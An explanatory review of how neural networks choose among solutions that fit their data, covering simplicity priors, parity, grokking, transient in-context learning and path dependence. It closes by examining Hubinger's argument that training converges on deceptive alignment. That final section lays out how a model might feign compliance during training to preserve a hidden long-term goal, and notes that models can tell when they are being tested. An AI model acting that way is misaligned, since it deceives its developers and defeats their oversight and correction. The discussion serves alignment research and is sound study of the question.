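- From networks to programs: a learner that averages over programs with limited time and memory predicts nearly as well as any given network. Its extra loss is at most the bits needed to specify the network's parameters, plus the bits needed to describe the network's design.
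- From programs to networks: a learner that averages over the parameter settings of a network predicts nearly as well as any given efficient program. Its extra loss is at most the length of the program, plus the bits needed to set up a universal machine inside the network.

If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than switching programming languages. Bushnaq expects something like the conjecture from networks to programs to hold, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network. The conjecture from programs to networks is probably false for many network designs, because those designs can't simulate a universal machine. For example, Bushnaq's definition of a network includes polynomials with adjustable coefficients, and random polynomials are unlikely to behave like random programs.

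Recurrent networks can simulate such a machine, and so can transformers, the design behind most language models, if they write out intermediate steps. Even for these designs, Bushnaq has not found a proof, because of unused parameters. Unused bits at the end of a program do nothing, but an unused part of a network may disturb the output unless other parameters have particular values that prevent this. Bushnaq's attempts therefore kept producing bounds with the program length multiplied by some factor. With a factor of 10, the bound for a 100-bit program would allow 1,000 bits of extra loss, which is far too loose to settle a comparison that depends on 30 bits.

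In an online exchange with Hubinger, Nora Belrose rejected the whole comparison. Belrose argued that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a single arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs or circuits of varying length, so results about Solomonoff induction and speed priors don't apply to it. Hubinger conceded that Kolmogorov complexity is clearly wrong about some aspects of networks, but replied that the formalism is easy to adapt to algorithms of fixed size, and Belrose asked for an example.

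Bushnaq's bounded learner favours simple predictors even though all its programs have the same length, so varying length is not essential to the argument. A network's fixed running time is a more serious difficulty. A short program can loop for a million steps, while a network with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of work on every input. As Hänni points out, a function can easily have a small program without having a small circuit. Circuit size is therefore a more plausible measure of simplicity than program length for a single pass through a network. Models that reason in writing before they answer can run for longer, which is one reason Ebtekar and colleagues see leading models as moving towards universal computation.

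### Parity

Even if a network's prior matched program length exactly, gradient descent would still have to find the solution that prior favours, and for at least one simple problem it provably can't.

A parity function takes 100 binary inputs, some of which have been secretly chosen, and reports whether an even number of the chosen inputs are 1. A program for it needs 100 bits to specify which inputs are chosen and a short loop to count the 1s among them. Solomonoff induction therefore loses at most about 100 bits, plus a constant, before it predicts almost perfectly. Ordinary algebra also works, because each labelled example gives one linear equation about which inputs are chosen, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to identify them all.

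Gradient descent gets stuck on parity because an almost perfect solution has no lower loss than guessing. Suppose the answer depends on 50 input bits and a network has identified 49 of them. The missing bit is 1 half the time, and each time it reverses the right answer, so the network is correct on exactly half of all inputs, no better than guessing. The loss therefore has no slope leading from a useless solution to the almost perfect one.

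The same point can be made exactly. Write the two possible answers as +1 and −1. Let p(x) be the correct answer for input x and f(x) the network's output, and let g(x) be the rate at which f(x) changes when we change one particular parameter. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for that parameter is

average over all x of 2 · ( f(x) − p(x) ) · g(x).

The correct answers affect this only through the average of p(x) · g(x), which measures the correlation between p and g. There are 2^100 possible parity functions, one for each choice of inputs. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all x, so they have zero correlation and act like perpendicular axes. The squared correlations of g with all the parity functions add up to the average of g(x)², just as a vector's squared coordinates add up to its squared length. On average, each parity function's share of this total is 2^(−100).

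The part of the gradient that depends on the target is therefore typically about 2^(−50) times the size of g, or one part in 10^15. Random variation between examples is much larger, so a learner would have to average over something like 10^30 examples to detect this part.

This derivation holds for any g, whatever the network's design or parameter settings, so a larger or deeper network would do no better on most parity functions. The result does depend on the number of candidate functions. If we know that only two of the 100 inputs are chosen, there are 4,950 candidates, and the signal can be more than one percent of the size of g, which is large enough for gradient descent to use. The result also assumes that gradients are averaged over many examples or have limited precision. Someone could in principle design a network that uses exact gradients from single examples to carry out the algebra,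 but ordinary training does not do this.

### Solutions need a route

Vaintrob sees parity as an extreme case of a general pattern, in which training favours the most economical solution that is a small change from the network's current one, rather than the most economical solution overall. Any algorithm a network learns therefore needs what Vaintrob calls a "learning story", a chain of small changes that connects it to a typical random starting point. Vaintrob doubts that training finds the solution with the largest parameter volume in any interesting real case. Hänni gives the example of the wheel, a simple idea that people can think of but that evolution, which also works by small changes, struggles to produce.

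Bushnaq agreed that it matters a great deal whether training can find a solution, and described the volume argument as a simplified first approximation. Bushnaq and Vaintrob disagree about how much small steps can achieve in the long run. Bushnaq argues that a learner that makes only small changes may still pick up rules about what to try next, and that over time those rules can lead it to solutions that direct descent would never reach. Vaintrob similarly allows that a network that already had some grasp of language and logic could solve parity quickly by a different route. For example, a language model could write and run a short program to solve the equations. A solution that a freshly initialised network cannot reach may thus become reachable later, but we cannot predict when from its program length.

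The experiments with digits don't contradict this. A network that has learned to recognise a few features of even digits already makes fewer mistakes, so SGD can improve in small steps and reach nearly everything that random sampling favours. But the experiments rely on a Gaussian process, and it is not clear that such a process prefers small circuits. Hänni suspects from rough calculations that infinitely wide networks in general behave more like polynomial fitting on functions with binary inputs, perhaps because they don't learn useful intermediate quantities. If the same is true for images of digits, a close match between SGD and the Gaussian process is little evidence that SGD prefers short programs or small circuits.

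Hänni and Vaintrob also describe networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group. The trained network appears to add up the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance, so that their errors cancel. Hänni compares this to Solomonoff induction, which averages the programs consistent with the data. If large networks work like this too, one trained network may contain several competing hypotheses, which would make it less different than it seems from an ideal learner that keeps them all. However, the collection of circuits need not be the shortest solution. Vaintrob expects training to find solutions that are more modular than the shortest ones, because a network can learn separate parts one at a time.

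### Same data, different rules

If the path training takes affects the result, runs that differ only by chance may produce different models. Hubinger's two scenarios for how training picks a model differ on whether this happens. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen tested it in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies saw the same examples, and only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer varied.

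The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test sentences, with accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Some copies had evidently learned to predict that one sentence implies the other whenever both use the same words, a rule that works for most of the training examples.

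This is direct evidence of path dependence, and it rules out the idea that training reliably finds the simplest rule that fits. A Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent ends with the same weights on the possible rules whatever order the examples arrive in. But the result is compatible with the claim that training resembles random sampling, because random draws also differ from one another. Mingard and colleagues' million runs also ended in hundreds of different functions. To find out whether the path training takes makes some rules more common than their parameter volume would suggest, we would need to know how often random parameters that fit BERT's training data give each rule. Nobody can sample a model that large in this way.

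### Good orbits without Newton's law

Gradient descent fails to find a solution to the parity problem. On other problems, it can succeed at its task and still miss the short program that generated the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million of these solar systems, or 20 billion tokens, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

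Many different rules may give good predictions, so the researchers looked at how the network extrapolates to find out what it had learned. They trained it a little further on small datasets whose answers depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities in the system. A network that represented orbits in Newton's terms should use these quantities to extrapolate from such data. But this network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

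They also trained it to output the gravitational force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses, divided by the squared distance. For one sample of simulated solar systems, the search returned the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses. It returned a different formula for each of the five samples, and none was correct. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

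A search of this kind returns a formula even if the answers follow no law, so the five formulas show that the network had no consistent law, not that it had five. They also aren't evidence of path dependence, because Vafa and colleagues applied one trained network to five sets of data. Measuring path dependence would require training many networks and comparing them.

The same paper has a clearer example of what a network may learn instead of the full rule. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of the board game Othello, and later trained one of them to reconstruct the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. Its original training had only required it to predict legal moves.

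*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the transformer's failure in the orbit experiment to how it received its data, so the experiment may not show that transformers can't find Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were close together. It had to learn the geometry of space from examples, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined the released network, points on a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud in its internal coordinates. A network can hardly work out a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

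Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem and gave them positions as ordinary numbers. When these networks predicted many steps ahead, small errors built up quickly, and sometimes the predicted planet fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training mostly fixed this, and the networks trained this way predicted better than ones that used bins.

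The law these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, a network's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely. The network was apparently fitting an ellipse to the path and continuing the curve, as Johannes Kepler might have done. With only two positions, the network encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method of calculating motion from force, because over a short interval the next position depends only on the last two.

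The evidence for these two methods comes from linear probes, which test whether a simple formula can read a quantity off the network's activity. A probe can show that the information is there without showing that the network uses it, and researchers have to know in advance what to look for. Still, the change from one pattern to the other was clear, and it came from the network's design, so it is evidence about inductive bias rather than path dependence.

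The experiment also confounds simplicity with accuracy. Networks that saw more positions made smaller errors, because fitting an ellipse to many noisy points is more reliable than estimating a force from two. Training could therefore have favored Kepler's method in networks with a long memory because it was more accurate, regardless of which program was shorter.

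## What changes when training stops early or runs longer?

Models trained for the same length of time can learn different rules, as the copies of BERT did. A single model can also change its rule during training, sometimes long after its accuracy has stopped improving. The later rule is more general than the earlier one in some experiments and less general in others. A conclusion about the rule learned by the end of training can therefore overstate or understate how general the rule is in a model whose training stopped sooner.

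### Memorising first, generalising later

Addition can wrap around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The full table of sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. A network trained on part of the table can memorise those entries or learn the rule, which also gives the missing ones. In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues discovered that small networks often memorise first and learn the rule much later. Such a network soon gets every training entry right but does badly on the missing ones. Little seems to change for a long time, and then its accuracy on the missing entries climbs to 100 percent. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

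Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to competition between two circuits, meaning internal mechanisms that compute an answer. One circuit stores the training entries and the other computes the rule. Both get every training entry right, so the difference between them has to come from elsewhere in the training objective. With weight decay of strength α, the objective is

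average log loss on the training data + (α/2) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖, the norm of the parameters, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Once a circuit gives the right answers, larger parameters make it more confident. This lowers the log loss but raises the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it reaches a given confidence with a small norm.

If the memorising circuit needs a norm of 20 to reach a given level of confidence and the general circuit needs 10, the memorising circuit's penalty is four times as large, because the penalty grows with the square of the norm. Training can then lower the objective by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though accuracy on the training entries is already perfect. Generalisation is delayed because the general circuit develops more slowly. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues saw this delay when the general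 circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When it was equally fast, there was no delay, and when it was less efficient, the network never generalised.

The size of the dataset determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit needs more parameter norm for each extra entry, while a circuit that computes the rule needs the same norm however many entries there are. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size. To check this, the researchers trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others that relied almost entirely on the rule. For a given confidence, the norm grew with the dataset in the networks that memorised and stayed constant in those that relied on the rule.

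The theory also predicted something nobody had reported, that a network could lose a rule it had learned. The researchers took one-layer transformers that had learned the rule from the full table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining entries fell from 100 percent to near zero. The networks saw no new examples, so removing old ones was enough to cause the drop. The strength of the weight decay didn't affect the result, as the theory predicts, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more.

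Near the critical size, training may take impractically long to settle. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 entries, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on unseen entries. Many others stayed at that level for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

An ideal learner with a simplicity prior would also switch from the table to the rule as the data grow, but probably after far fewer examples. A program that lists the answers needs about 6.8 bits for each one, while a program for the rule has a fixed length. Varma and colleagues put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 entries. Listing 1,500 answers takes roughly 10,000 bits, while a short program for addition that wraps around probably needs a few hundred at most. This comparison is rough because norms and bits are different measures.

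Weight decay does not fully explain grokking, since grokking can also occur without it, although usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect. They also expect the sudden jump only in tasks like arithmetic, where there are no intermediate circuits between one that memorises and one that fully generalises. Language involves many circuits, which are learned at different speeds and differ in efficiency.

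### Grammar after accuracy levels off

A similar delay occurs when small transformers learn grammar. To turn "the dog that can bark will sleep" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb, which here is "can". For a sentence such as "the dog will chase the cat", the two rules produce the same question.

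In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers on 100,000 examples that fitted both rules. Accuracy on new sentences of the same kind soon levelled off. If training stopped there, as it had in earlier studies, the networks chose the right first word in fewer than 40 percent of the sentences that distinguish the rules. After 300,000 steps, the average for the best depth was almost 90 percent. On a second task, putting verbs into the right form for a given tense, that average rose from under 50 percent to almost 80 percent.

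Longer training wasn't enough. Most runs succeeded at a medium depth, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never succeeded. The result for tenses is also weaker evidence about grammar than it looks, because a network can do well on that task by making the main verb agree with the first noun in the sentence, according to *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024). *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) says that earlier researchers attributed the preference for hierarchical rules to the network's design or training objective, and emphasises the training data instead.

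These networks switched from one rule to another even though both gave the right answer to every training example. An ideal learner never changes the odds between two hypotheses that make identical predictions. But gradient descent can move from one rule to the other, because the networks that implement them may differ slightly in confidence or in the size of their parameters.

### An ability that appears and then fades

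In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its input to do a task it hasn't seen in training, without changing its parameters. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can disappear during training while the training loss keeps falling.

Researchers showed a transformer eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by one without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last picture, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To see which method it used, the researchers relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each test sequence. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

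The 12-layer network first learned to copy, and its accuracy on the relabelled sequences rose above chance. As training continued towards 50 million steps, this accuracy declined and the network relied more on memorised labels. An earlier study with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, so it could not have shown the decline. Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Using more characters slowed it, and penalising large parameters (weight decay) seemed to prevent it over the training lengths tested, although too strong a penalty brought it back. Varma and colleagues suggest that copying survives under weight decay for the same reason that grokking happens, which is that the general circuit is more efficient.

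In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer with 12,800 characters and found that a hybrid method replaced copying. The network recalled the label it had memorised for a character, but used it only if that label appeared in the sequence. When the researchers swapped the two labels in a sequence, the network copied the swapped label early in training, but gave the memorised one after about 20 million training sequences.

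The two methods used most of the same circuit. The second layer hardly changed after it had formed, and the switch between methods happened in the first layer. This sharing helps explain why copying appeared at all. When the researchers trained a new network on sequences with reshuffled labels, so that only copying could work, it made little progress for a long time. When they gave it the finished second layer from the earlier run, it learned quickly. Copying emerged more easily when the hybrid method was also available, because part of the circuit could serve both.

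A small change to the data reversed the final outcome. In the original task, the matching picture and the last picture were usually different drawings of the same character. When Singh and colleagues made the two pictures identical, copying became easier and persisted. It also persisted in 12-layer networks over the training lengths they tested. So the method that training favours in the long run can depend on the data, even with the same network design and set of characters.

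### Tasks outside the training mix

The same conflict between a memorised list and a general method arises in linear regression, where the best possible predictions are known exactly. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) defined each task by eight hidden numbers, w. The transformer saw a sequence of up to 16 inputs x with their outputs, each equal to w · x plus noise, and had to predict each output before seeing it. The training tasks came from a fixed set, but every sequence had new inputs and new noise.

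The lowest possible training loss belongs to a predictor that remembers the whole stock. It weights each task by how well it explains the examples so far, then averages their predictions. This is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks. For tasks outside the stock, the best predictor is ridge regression, which assumes only that the hidden numbers come from a normal distribution. It estimates them as

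(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists the outputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix.

For example, suppose a task has one hidden number, a slope, and the stock contains only the slopes 1 and 3. A new task has slope 2.2, and the first ten examples all have x = 1 and y = 2.2. With a noise variance of 0.25, the memorising predictor gives odds of about nine million to one for slope 3 over slope 1, so it predicts 3 for the next output. Ridge regression predicts 2.15.

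When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With 32,768 tasks, each seen about 3,900 times, it behaved like ridge regression and did well on new tasks, although its training loss was higher than it could have been. When the number of tasks was large but below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, more training moved the transformer towards the memorising predictor, while above the threshold it moved the transformer towards ridge regression.

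This result shows a limit of reasoning from a perfectly optimised network, which would compute the exact Bayesian average over its training mix. The transformer departed from that average systematically, towards a broader prior, which made it better on tasks that had no weight in the training mix. Li and Teng's bounds give no guarantees for such tasks.

To check whether the networks were simply undertrained, Raventós and colleagues trained smaller ones for two million steps, four times as long as before. Below a threshold of about 2,900 tasks, most networks approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The step at which they came closest grew roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. Above the threshold, networks kept getting closer until training ended. The researchers concluded that the learning process itself differs below and above the threshold, but acknowledged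 that the runs were finite and the learning rate was falling.

### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a single formula for these shifts. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor M and a general predictor G. The weights come from the log odds of M over G after N training steps:

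log odds = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here ΔL is how much lower M's average loss is than G's on the training tasks, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of M and G. The researchers estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. M needs a list of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

This is a modified form of the ideal learner's calculation. If β is 1, the second term is the logarithm of the prior odds under a universal prior. If α is also 0, the evidence for M grows in proportion to the amount of training, as it does for a Bayesian learner. A positive α makes evidence accumulate more slowly. The researchers derive this by assuming that a network's loss falls as a power of training length.

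Suppose the complexity term is 30, ΔL is 0.01 and γ is 1. M overtakes G after 3,000 steps if α = 0, and after 9 million if α = 0.5. In the second case, doubling the complexity term quadruples the time to 36 million steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task, and on predicting the colour of balls drawn from one of several urns. For each set of conditions, they fitted α, β and γ to some combinations of training length and number of tasks, then predicted the network's outputs for all combinations. In regression, the formula explained 97 percent of the variation on average. It matched 92 percent of the network's classifications, and its rank correlation with the network's outputs in the urn task was 0.97. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, although the last two crossovers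 came later than predicted.

A fit this close, with three adjustable constants, is good evidence that loss and some kind of complexity both matter in these tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the relevant complexity is program length. Another measure that grew as a power of the number of tasks could fit about as well, because most of the change in K comes from the growing list of tasks and the exponent β is free. Wurgaft and colleagues call the assumed link between program length and a transformer's complexity a crucial limitation. They also found that wider networks had a smaller β, and so a weaker preference for the simpler predictor.

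Their results cast doubt on the regression threshold. In the urn task, networks kept drifting slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. If the same is true of regression, the networks that resembled ridge regression would have begun to memorise in a much longer run, rather than staying at a different limit. But the drift was observed in the urn task, and regression networks may not behave the same way. The formula also allows the crossover time to approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

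Other researchers explain the shifts by differences in learning speed. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) proposes that separate circuits memorise and generalise, and that each learns more slowly once the other has reduced part of the loss. The experiment with reshuffled labels supports this kind of explanation, at least for copying. If only loss and complexity mattered, removing the rival method should have helped the network learn to copy, but it learned much more slowly. Grokking is also hard to reconcile with the formula, which favours the less complex predictor early in training, when there is little evidence, yet the arithmetic networks memorised first.

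Singular learning theory gives a similar trade-off without assuming anything about program length. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare regions of a network's parameter space around two solutions. After n training examples, minus the logarithm of a region's Bayesian weight is approximately

n · loss + λ · ln n,

where λ is small if many nearby parameter settings work almost as well. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and a more accurate one has λ = 20, with a loss lower by 0.01 nats. Bayesian learning then favours the simple solution until about 9,100 examples, and the accurate one after that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that the simple solution could be a misaligned one, even when the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

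If the two solutions have equal loss, the formula implies that doubling the number of examples multiplies the odds for the simple solution by 2^10, or about a thousand. This happens because the range of acceptable parameter settings shrinks faster around the complicated solution as data accumulate. In induction over programs, by contrast, the odds between two programs with identical predictions would stay fixed. The formula comes from a theorem about Bayesian learning, however, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters with the most Bayesian weight.

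### Simple statistics come first

Early in training, networks rely on crude features of their data. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed that networks learn averages first, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complicated patterns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) by editing photographs. For example, they might change the pixels in a picture of an aeroplane so that the averages and pairwise correlations matched those of bird pictures. To a person, the edited picture could still look like an aeroplane.

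After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40 percent of the edited pictures to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. By the end of training, the figure had often fallen below 10 percent because the networks had learned to use more of the picture.

The researchers also tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints. They generated nonsense text that matched the training data in how often each token appeared, or in how often each token followed the one before it. The models got better at predicting this text until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, then got worse until about step 1,000 as they learned to expect real language. Later, most surpassed their early peak, apparently by picking up the frequencies from the nonsense text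 itself. The first two stages took less than 1 percent of Pythia's 143,000 steps, and neither model size nor the random seed made much difference.

Early in training, a model is simple in a different sense from the one used in Solomonoff induction, which measures simplicity by description length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so a full table of pair frequencies has a very long description. Gradient descent learns such statistics early because each one improves prediction on its own.

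*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order in networks that generate images. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a transformer learned to predict sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. When the training sequences came from only a few sources, it briefly identified the source from the frequencies of single symbols, then settled on the better method of using pairs of symbols.

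The order in which networks learn patterns is more certain than its cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may simply learn whatever patterns are unusually common in their data. If those patterns also tend to be simple, the order would come from nature or from how people collect data.

### Which way an early stop errs

Whether stopping early helps depends on which solution the network learns faster and which gives the lower training objective in the end. Neither the faster-learned solution nor the one with the lower objective has to be the one that generalises better.

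| Task | Learned first | Favoured in the end | Solution that works better on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap-around addition, with enough entries | Memorised table | General rule | Later |
| Forming questions | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main auxiliary | Later |
| Labelling characters | Copying from the sequence | Memorised labels | Earlier |
| Regression, with a moderate number of tasks | Ridge regression | Memorised tasks | Earlier |
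| Predicting text | Token frequencies | Longer patterns | Later |

Stopping early therefore gives a more general solution than training to the limit in some tasks and a cruder one in others. Training can also move from complex solutions to simpler ones. In the addition task, the network memorises the table before it learns the rule, although the rule has a much shorter program.

Developers can't tell the cases apart by watching the training loss, which fell while the character network was losing the ability to copy. Ordinary test accuracy stayed flat while the grammar networks were learning the more general rule. The researchers noticed these changes only because they built tests on which the competing solutions gave different answers.

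### Evidence from language models

Most of these experiments used small networks on artificial tasks. The exception is the early order of learning, which Belrose and colleagues found in language models with up to 12 billion parameters. *Position* cites two studies from 2025 as support for this order. One of them found a small part of language models that forms early in training and predicts each token from the previous one.

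Grokking is harder to look for in large models. They see most of their training text only about once, so they don't go through a long period of repeated training on examples they have already memorised (*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, 2025). In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for an equivalent. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They then compared pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text with pairs whose phrase didn't.

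The models reached 80 percent accuracy on phrases in the training text before they did on other phrases. In the 60-million-parameter model, the delay was statistically significant for five of six grammatical patterns, though the researchers had chosen patterns in which a delay would be measurable. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text are also likely to be more common and perhaps easier, and the comparison with random splits doesn't rule out that explanation. In addition, a phrase counted as seen even if it first appeared after the model had reached 80 percent. The result is consistent with a move from familiar phrases to a general rule, but it is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments.

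Studies of in-context learning in language models mainly show how the ability appears. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) found that this ability improves fastest in Pythia between 1 and 2 billion tokens of training. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) found an abrupt improvement at about the same time, between steps 512 and 1,000. Models of every size that could do that study's task learned to handle familiar kinds of input before unfamiliar ones, and larger models did not close this gap.

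The evidence that in-context learning fades later in training still comes from artificial tasks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes the effect in another classification task. In *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, Panwar et al. (2023) saw transformers generalise to a full range of mathematical functions and then lose that ability. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, by Chan, Chen and colleagues, derives both the rise and the fall of in-context learning from a simplified model that selects between in-context and in-weight prediction.

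Singh and colleagues suggest that language models might keep the ability for longer because language has a huge number of different items, most of them rare. Both properties slowed the decline in their experiments. Weight decay, which developers often use, may also help. The risk of losing the ability should be greatest for small models trained far beyond the compute-optimal point, because there is more time for memorised answers to replace a general method.

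## Is deceptive alignment what training converges to?

The experiments on early stopping compared rules for adding numbers, forming questions and labelling pictures. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* similarly compares the goals a model might acquire. Hubinger concludes that training leads by default to deceptive alignment.

Hubinger's confidence depends on how far training goes, and more so for language models than for reinforcement learning. In the comments on the talk, Hubinger gave a rough estimate of a 70 percent chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment if developers kept scaling up GPT-style language models forever. If such models were the first route to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), Hubinger put the chance that they would be deceptively aligned at about 30 percent. For reinforcement learning in complex environments,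 the corresponding estimates were 90 and 80 percent.

### Hubinger's argument

The argument starts from three premises.

1. Training covers so many situations that a model can do well only if it fully understands the training objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin would expose the mistake. Hubinger imagines that developers find and correct every mistake of this kind, and calls this the limit of adversarial training.
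2. A model that understands the world this well also understands that it is in training and how the training works.
3. Three kinds of model then perform perfectly. An internally aligned model has the training objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and does what the developers want so that training will leave that goal alone.

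Hubinger borrows a comparison from Buck Shlegeris, in which three people follow the Bible exactly. Jesus already wants what God wants, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to say, and Blaise Pascal wants to stay out of hell. We could not tell them apart by watching them obey. The three kinds of model likewise perform equally well in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Hubinger works through the argument for both low and high path dependence.

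With low path dependence, training finds the simplest model that fits the data. Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning and a goal. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models need roughly the same knowledge and planning procedure, so they differ in simplicity only in how long a description their goal needs. An internally aligned model has to contain the whole training objective. A corrigibly aligned model needs only a pointer to the right part of its knowledge, but the pointer has to be exact. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, including the one with the shortest description. If the training objective becomes more complicated, the first two descriptions get longer and the third does not.

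The deceptive model has to compute more when it runs, because it must work out that pleasing the developers is necessary for its goal. A training method that favoured fast models would therefore disfavour it. Hubinger doubts that such a method would be practical. On a translation task, the smallest networks that could fit the training data had the worst results on new data, which Hubinger takes as a sign that models chosen for minimal computation generalise badly.

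If training is highly path-dependent, the path it takes matters more than the length of the goal's description. Early in training, a model has crude proxies for the objective, such as going right. Training improves these proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time. To produce an internally aligned model, training would have to perfect the proxies before the model learned about the training process, which Hubinger thinks is very unlikely for a complicated objective. More probably, the model will at some point know more about what the developers want than its goals reflect.

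Gradient descent can close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the model's knowledge of the objective. But many pointers are only nearly right, like a duckling's rule that the first thing it sees is its mother, and correcting them takes many steps. Gradient descent can instead keep a proxy and extend its time horizon. A model that understands training and whose goal is to have gold coins forever has a reason to do everything the developers want for now. Hubinger considers this a small change that immediately gives the best performance the model's knowledge allows. After that, the content of the goal does not affect performance, so training exerts no pressure to change it.

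### Which premises need a limit?

The first premise holds only in the limit of full coverage, which long training doesn't guarantee. An agent trained only on levels where the coin is at the right-hand edge never has a reason to aim for the coin, however long it trains. If the data isn't varied enough, crude proxies such as "go right" survive. The resulting model is misaligned, but its mistakes are easy to provoke, since anyone who moves the coin will see the agent run past it.

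Joseph Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on deceptive alignment (which it calls scheming), separates coverage from what it calls slack. A training run with little slack pushes the model hard towards the highest reward it could get, while a run with a lot of slack leaves room for models that get less. Suppose that every gold object in training is a coin. However little slack there is, training can't distinguish a model that collects coins from one that collects gold. With more slack, it might also produce a model that sometimes goes after something red.

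The premise that the model understands its own training does not seem to require unlimited data and computation. Hubinger said in 2022 that language models did not yet have this understanding, but he expected them to gain it because they have to predict text about machine learning, among other things. According to a later comment on the talk, research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, seems to support this prediction. A network can evidently learn a great deal about training while its loss could still fall much further.

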